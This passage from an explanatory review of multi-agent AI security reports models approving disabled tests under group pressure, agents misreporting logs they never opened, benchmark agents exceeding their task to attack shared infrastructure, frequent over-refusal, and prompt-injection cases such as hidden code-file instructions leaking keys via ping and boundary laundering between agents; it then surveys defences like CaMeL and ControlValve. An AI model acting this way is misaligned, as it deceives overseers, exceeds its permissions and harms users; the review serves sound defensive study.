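Passing on a request could plausibly make it more effective by stripping away suspicious context. The hidden text included a message meant to persuade the first agent, but that agent forwarded only the command, so the second agent never saw the context that might have led it to refuse.

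More recent models are much better at resisting pressure from a single teammate. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, put models in small teams where one scripted member repeatedly pushed for an unsafe shortcut. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of these tests, while open-weight models passed 75%.

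Some of the strong models were more likely to give in under group pressure. In one task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request. It approved in only 8% with 15 neutral teammates, so the increase came from the support rather than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved. An orchestrator could face similar agreement if several sub-agents read the same false page, even if none of them had an independent reason to believe it.

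Wanting to help other agents has already contributed to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate and joined an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure, although they recognised it was outside their task. According to Wu and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and partly blamed "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

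The agent in charge can also make false reports, even with no attacker involved. In another of the team's tests, a model had to review the work of its teammates, one of which had deleted log entries to hide a forbidden change. In 74% of runs with 16 teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and still made claims about every log. They never did this with four or fewer teammates. The flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so they failed because they hadn't opened it, not because they were willing to hide the deletion.

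### Giving up a right answer to agree

Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question so that they will correct each other, but an agent can drop a right answer because the others disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares this with the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give a wrong answer. People went along with a unanimous group 32% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the six models that could solve the paper's tasks most reliably.

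The same study tested 12 models in all and found that each tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. This is partly sensible, since an unsure agent should give more weight to other opinions. But it means agents are most likely to defer on difficult questions, where a second opinion would be most useful.

An agent that changes its answer isn't always conforming to its peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had GPT-4o agents reconsider their answers in three ways: without seeing other agents' answers, after seeing those answers, and after seeing both the answers and the reasoning. Some agents changed their answers even in the first case. When at least one peer had the right answer, agents were more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, after adjustment for how much support their first answer had. Debate can therefore help, but only if at least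 one agent in the group is right.

An agent that joins the majority may still have the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as naming the capital of the country where a dish comes from, which requires first identifying the country. The researchers looked for these facts in the models' internal activity after the models had switched to the majority's answer. In three of four models, they found evidence of both the agent's own intermediate fact and the one behind the majority's answer. This suggests that a unanimous vote can overstate how much the agents agree, though it doesn't prove that they still believed their first answers.

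Whether an agent believes a false claim also depends on how the claim is presented. In simulations with 18 models, Wang and Mannby found that models that resisted a peer's unsupported claim tended to believe forged documents. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an unsupported claim but accepted the forged document every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, accepted the unsupported claim 51% of the time and the forged document 8% of the time. A model that has become better at resisting unsupported claims may therefore still be easy to mislead with something that looks like evidence.

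### Agents with different owners

Agents that work for the same user at least share a goal. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, meaning the people or organisations they work for, and points out that such agents may have reasons to misreport what they know. An airline's agent might falsely say that no cheaper seats are left, because the airline earns more from the expensive ones.

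An assistant may not know whether it is dealing with a person or another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that organisations may test their agents on the assumption that the other party is a person. Organisations can ask other agents to identify themselves but cannot force them to, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines.

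Agents can also fail to check whether they should obey the person instructing them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked live agents they did not own to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, including disclosing 124 email records, and refused only when a request looked openly suspicious.

When agents do consider identity, a label can mislead them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave an orchestrator four sub-agents, one with a harmful private goal. Each had a label that could show whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator received the harmful agent's advice in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when the family labels were reversed. In the paper's examples, the mix of models changed along with the labels, so the labels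 may not explain the whole difference.

Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, orchestrators acted on the harmful sub-agent's advice in an average of 72.0% of the cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it. Mao and colleagues list only 760 such runs out of 27,826, so the rates for particular systems may be based on few cases. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, no sub-agent contradicted any of the advice in 48.8% of tasks.

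Agents with different owners seem to check each other's claims no more carefully than agents with the same owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents repeated calculations, but none repeated a search. Automated tools did much of the sorting, so the researchers may have missed a few cases.

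In these cases, false status information led agents to give up even though no attacker was involved. One agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a command-line program. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying. In another case, a merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while a warehouse list showed units available. The agent noted the conflict but still gave up on the purchase.

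### What a final answer cannot reveal

A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss almost all of this. GAIA's scoring function marks an attempt as a success if the system reports the correct enrolment figure for the acne trial, even if a malicious page led it to run a harmful program during the search. In the experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, every model that installed malicious software because of a document or another agent still gave the user a correct answer.

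Checking more of the outcome doesn't necessarily help. In one negotiation from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, agents for a client and a vendor settled a dispute for $24,000. Their agreement passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the problem. That agent scored 4 out of 10 in a separate review of its conduct.

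An agent can also make unsafe decisions and, by luck, cause little harm. In the tests by Mao's team, Kimi K2.6 had one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of a task, yet it acted on the harmful agent's advice every time another agent had contradicted that advice. The same decisions might have caused much more damage in a different set of tasks.

Most capability benchmarks also contain no deliberate deception, so even a full review of the logs would not show how a system responds to it. *TAMAS* (2025) combines 300 attack scenarios with 100 ordinary tasks, and reports that systems built with AutoGen and CrewAI are highly vulnerable. The ordinary tasks matter because a system that rejected every report would resist the attacks but be useless as an assistant.

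## How systems limit what one agent can make another do

An assistant has to accept most of what other agents report, so developers try to limit the effects of a false report. They can restrict what each agent can do, set the plan before any agent reads outside text, control which agents may call which others, have a model check each step, or verify who sent a message. These measures can also block legitimate work, so a fair test has to count completed tasks as well as attacks.

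*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of this kind. It has 97 harmless tasks, such as booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, set in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency and bank. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, which the researchers plant in data the agent will read. The benchmark measures how many harmless tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. A program checks the results because text that misleads an agent could also mislead an LLM judge.

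### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to limit what a misled agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the tools and permissions its job requires. An agent that looks up the acne trial, for example, has to read web pages but doesn't have to run programs or send email. A sandbox can enforce such limits on files, programs and network addresses from outside the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying the principle even to small tools. The standard `find` command can run other programs on the files it finds, so the paper suggests giving agents a tool that can only search.

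A basic tool filter worked well in AgentDojo. Before reading any outside data, GPT-4o chose the tools that the user's task required, and the software switched off the rest. The strongest attack succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the filter, while a planted message that used the right names for the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of cases without protection. The filter helps because many of the tasks only require reading, such as summarising emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send something. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has seen some results.

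Progent, a system for controlling tool calls, allows finer rules, such as one that lets an agent list a company's public code repositories but not its private ones. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and it does nothing about false text in an agent's output. A language model can also write and update the rules, but planted text might then cause that model to loosen them.

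Rules enforced outside the model can block an attack even when the model is fully compromised. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so that only the outside rules can stop it. No attack succeeded against either the paper's system or Progent in a comparison of the two. In interactive mode, the paper's system reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

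A small gap can defeat such limits in real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Devin and Cursor. In one, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make it use `ping` to leak a developer's secret keys. Isolation can also fail entirely, as in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, when agents got around it through infrastructure that their test environments shared.

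A person's approval is the last barrier before an irreversible action, such as a payment. It slows the work down, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The danger may also be hard to see. An agent that can't install a malicious package could add a line of code that makes a program require it, and the developer might install the package when the program fails to run.

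Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that people are needed most when a request is ambiguous. Even a perfect model can't know which emails a user considers urgent. It may also be unclear whether to install a package that a troubleshooting page recommends, and people often follow such advice without checking it. Asking users for approval only at ambiguous or irreversible steps would also mean fewer requests, so users might read them more carefully.

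### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle, under which untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
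|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it sees any results | Change the content of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
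| Dual LLM | One model plans using placeholders, and another without tools reads the outside text | Falsify the values behind the placeholders |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text is read | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion, if it is in the prompt |

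These designs are deliberately less flexible. An action selector can send a customer a link to their last order, but it can't read the order and decide what to do about it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and combining several designs.

### CaMeL, step by step

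CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs and adds labels to the data. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

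A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a program like this simplified one:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The system then carries out the program:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted.
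2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The planning model never sees either.
3. The interpreter labels both values as untrusted too, because they came from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow the assistant to fetch a document, but allow it to send one only to a trusted address.
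5. If the user's settings list Bob's address as trusted, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it asks the user to approve the address.

If someone added an instruction to the notes telling the agent to delete all the user's files, nothing would happen, because the program contains no such step. A false address for Bob is more dangerous because the program already includes sending an email. If the fixed plan were the only protection, the document would go to the wrong person. Willison's original 2023 dual-LLM design had this weakness, which CaMeL's labels are meant to fix.

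The labels can't show whether a value is true. If the notes name the wrong document, CaMeL could still send it to Bob's real address, unless a policy forbids Bob from reading it. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may start agreeing to everything.

### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program without seeing what any tool returns. Weaker models had the same difficulty with code actions in Rai's tests. The planning model also can't add a step when a tool returns an unexpected result.

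*SecureClaw* (2026) ran adapted versions of the released CaMeL and Progent code on AgentDojo and compared them with its own system, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same benchmark. One comes from FIDES, a system that labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and the other tracks where data came from. The two experiments were set up differently, so results can be compared within each experiment but not between them.

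| Experiment | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Built-in defence only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Policy on the origin of data | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

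CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many harmless tasks as Progent. Going from a few successful attacks to almost none can therefore mean completing far fewer harmless tasks. Of the two data policies, for example, the FIDES policy prevented only slightly more attacks than the other but completed about half as many tasks.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's results so that the models could write working programs.

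Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that work through a screen, because the planning model has to anticipate every pop-up and page layout. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

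The protected system reportedly retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure allows five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without this protection, the protected system solved 62 when given five attempts and only 31 when given one, so a user who gets one attempt would lose most of the agent's usefulness.

Foerster and colleagues also found that an attacker can choose which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one can lead the agent to another website. The agent is still following the plan exactly, so the protection does not stop it. Checking the screen with a second model did not reliably prevent this.

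### CaMeL in a team of agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each of which used CaMeL without any policies on the data. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

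The database agent returned the planted text as data, and neither its program nor the orchestrator's changed. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model followed the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

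They also prove that the problem applies generally to teams in which each sub-agent takes instructions from a single agent above it. Suppose one agent can read untrusted data. If it has a sub-agent, it can include the data in its instructions to that sub-agent. If it doesn't, it reports to an agent above it, which can include the data in its next instruction. Either way, some user requests will lead an agent to plan its actions from untrusted text, even if every agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes that users can make requests that require these sequences of calls.

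Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data. For example, to have a summary sent, the orchestrator would write "Send the provided content to the recipient" to the notification agent and pass the summary separately. The notification agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keep their labels when they move to another agent.

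The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

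Separate CaMeLs stopped nearly all attacks, and multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining ones, about nine. All of these had worked through boundary laundering, which supports the explanation. The extra protection lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Multi-CaMeL does not make sub-agents' reports more accurate. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar. The agent above it, which had written its program in advance, carried on without noticing. A fixed plan could also make the acne-trial mistake more likely, because the orchestrator can't look at a report and decide to ask about the dates.

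The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss indirect influence, such as when the program sets a value differently depending on what an untrusted page contains. They have not extended the method to agents that message each other freely, as in a decentralised team.

### Restricting which agent may call which

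ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls the calls between agents without requiring a complete program. According to Villa and colleagues, a language model draws up a graph of the permitted calls and writes a rule in ordinary language for each one before the agents read anything untrusted. During the task, a program checks that every call is in the graph, and a language model then judges whether the call's content and context satisfy the rule.

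For the clinical-trial question, the graph might let the orchestrator call only the browsing agent. If a web page led the browsing agent to report that the registry won't work until a program is run, the orchestrator might believe it and call the agent that runs programs. ControlValve would still block that call. It could also stop one agent from taking over after another has refused, as a file-reading agent did in the AutoGen run when it wrote the harmful program.

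The astronaut question is harder to protect because the team has to run a program to add up flight times. The graph must therefore permit that call, so safety depends on the rule and on the model that applies it. If the rule allows "any program needed for the task", a false report could still justify running a harmful program. Villa and colleagues point out that a rule that is too loose leaves a gap throughout the task.

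ControlValve should restrict an agent less than CaMeL does when the agent needs to react to results, since the agent can still choose among the permitted calls. But it can also block a legitimate recovery that nobody foresaw, such as asking the coding agent to read a file that the file-reading agent can't open. Like CaMeL, it doesn't stop the browsing agent from reporting a false enrolment figure, because that agent is supposed to report a figure.

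### Checking each step with a model

A checking model can compare each step an agent proposes with the user's request. If the user asked for an enrolment figure and the agent proposes to send an email, the checker should flag the step. This method doesn't need a fixed plan, and the model can assess situations that no rule covers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that defences that look for hidden instructions in data have failed against attackers who adapt to them. These defences use a language model to check the data, and if that model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, the text can mislead both.

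Checkers also stop legitimate work. In AgentDojo, a small model that looked for planted instructions raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it compared a detector from ProtectAI with spotlighting, which only marks outside text so that the agent can recognise it. Attacks succeeded about 7% of the time with the detector and 35% with spotlighting, but the agent completed 40.6% of tasks with the detector and 59.9% with spotlighting.

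Xiang and colleagues think that some security decisions need a model, because rules can't cover everything an agent may have to do. They propose showing this model only a short, structured description of a proposed change to the agent's plan, never raw web pages or emails, and having it decide only whether to allow the change. This would give an attacker much less room to influence the decision, and developers could train the model for that one job.

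### Proving who sent a message

An attacker might also pretend to be one of the agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents sign their messages and that systems verify the identity of MCP servers. To sign a message, the sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from it, which the receiver can check without knowing the key. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it since.

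A signature would stop a stranger from sending an assistant a false booking confirmation in the airline's name. But it wouldn't show that the airline's agent is telling the truth about cheaper seats, or that the agent hasn't itself been misled. In the job-applicant example, the orchestrator really did send the notification agent the message with the planted instruction, so a signature on it would have been valid.

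Knowing the sender can even make a false report more persuasive if agents treat identity as a sign of quality, as the orchestrators in Mao and colleagues' experiment seemed to do. Signatures are more useful for deciding what a sender may request and for tracing a false claim afterwards. Multi-CaMeL's labels instead record where a message's content originated.

According to the survey, no single protection is sufficient. It recommends combining several, including human review of irreversible actions. It also sorts the protections researchers have proposed by part of the system and timescale of attack, and finds none for seven of the 28 combinations.

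### Better-trained models or stricter systems

Researchers disagree about whether training can make these restrictions unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a system should treat its model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist manipulation, and attackers kept finding ways around the defences. The paper argues that attackers will probably keep getting around defences in language models too.

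Willison makes a similar point about detectors, arguing that a 99% success rate is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%. In the 2026 public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts.

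Good evidence also supports training models to resist prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so developers can improve resistance directly. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only reduce the number of tasks the model completed on that test.

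*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the change in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. The only protection added in this test that clearly helped was the one that worked on the model itself. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which worked at the command-line level. Rules may be less effective there because a single command can do many different things.

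Training can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. Without CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 completed 69.1% of the harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute Claude Fable 5's low score to frequent refusals, perhaps because the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

AgentDojo probably makes both approaches look better than they are. Xiang and colleagues note that only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through, so the benchmark understates how much a fixed plan hurts performance on less predictable work. Its standard attacks also don't adapt to the system under test, so GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. CaMeL's zero is more convincing because the system's structure explains it, but only for attacks that need a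 step outside the plan.

The case for structural limits is strongest for actions that can't be undone. A system can ensure that nothing on a web page leads to a payment, even if the page misleads its models, and no current training method can ensure this. The case is much weaker for research questions, because a secure system can still pass on a false enrolment figure. To catch the error, an agent has to treat the report as possibly wrong and check the source, which a fixed plan may not allow.
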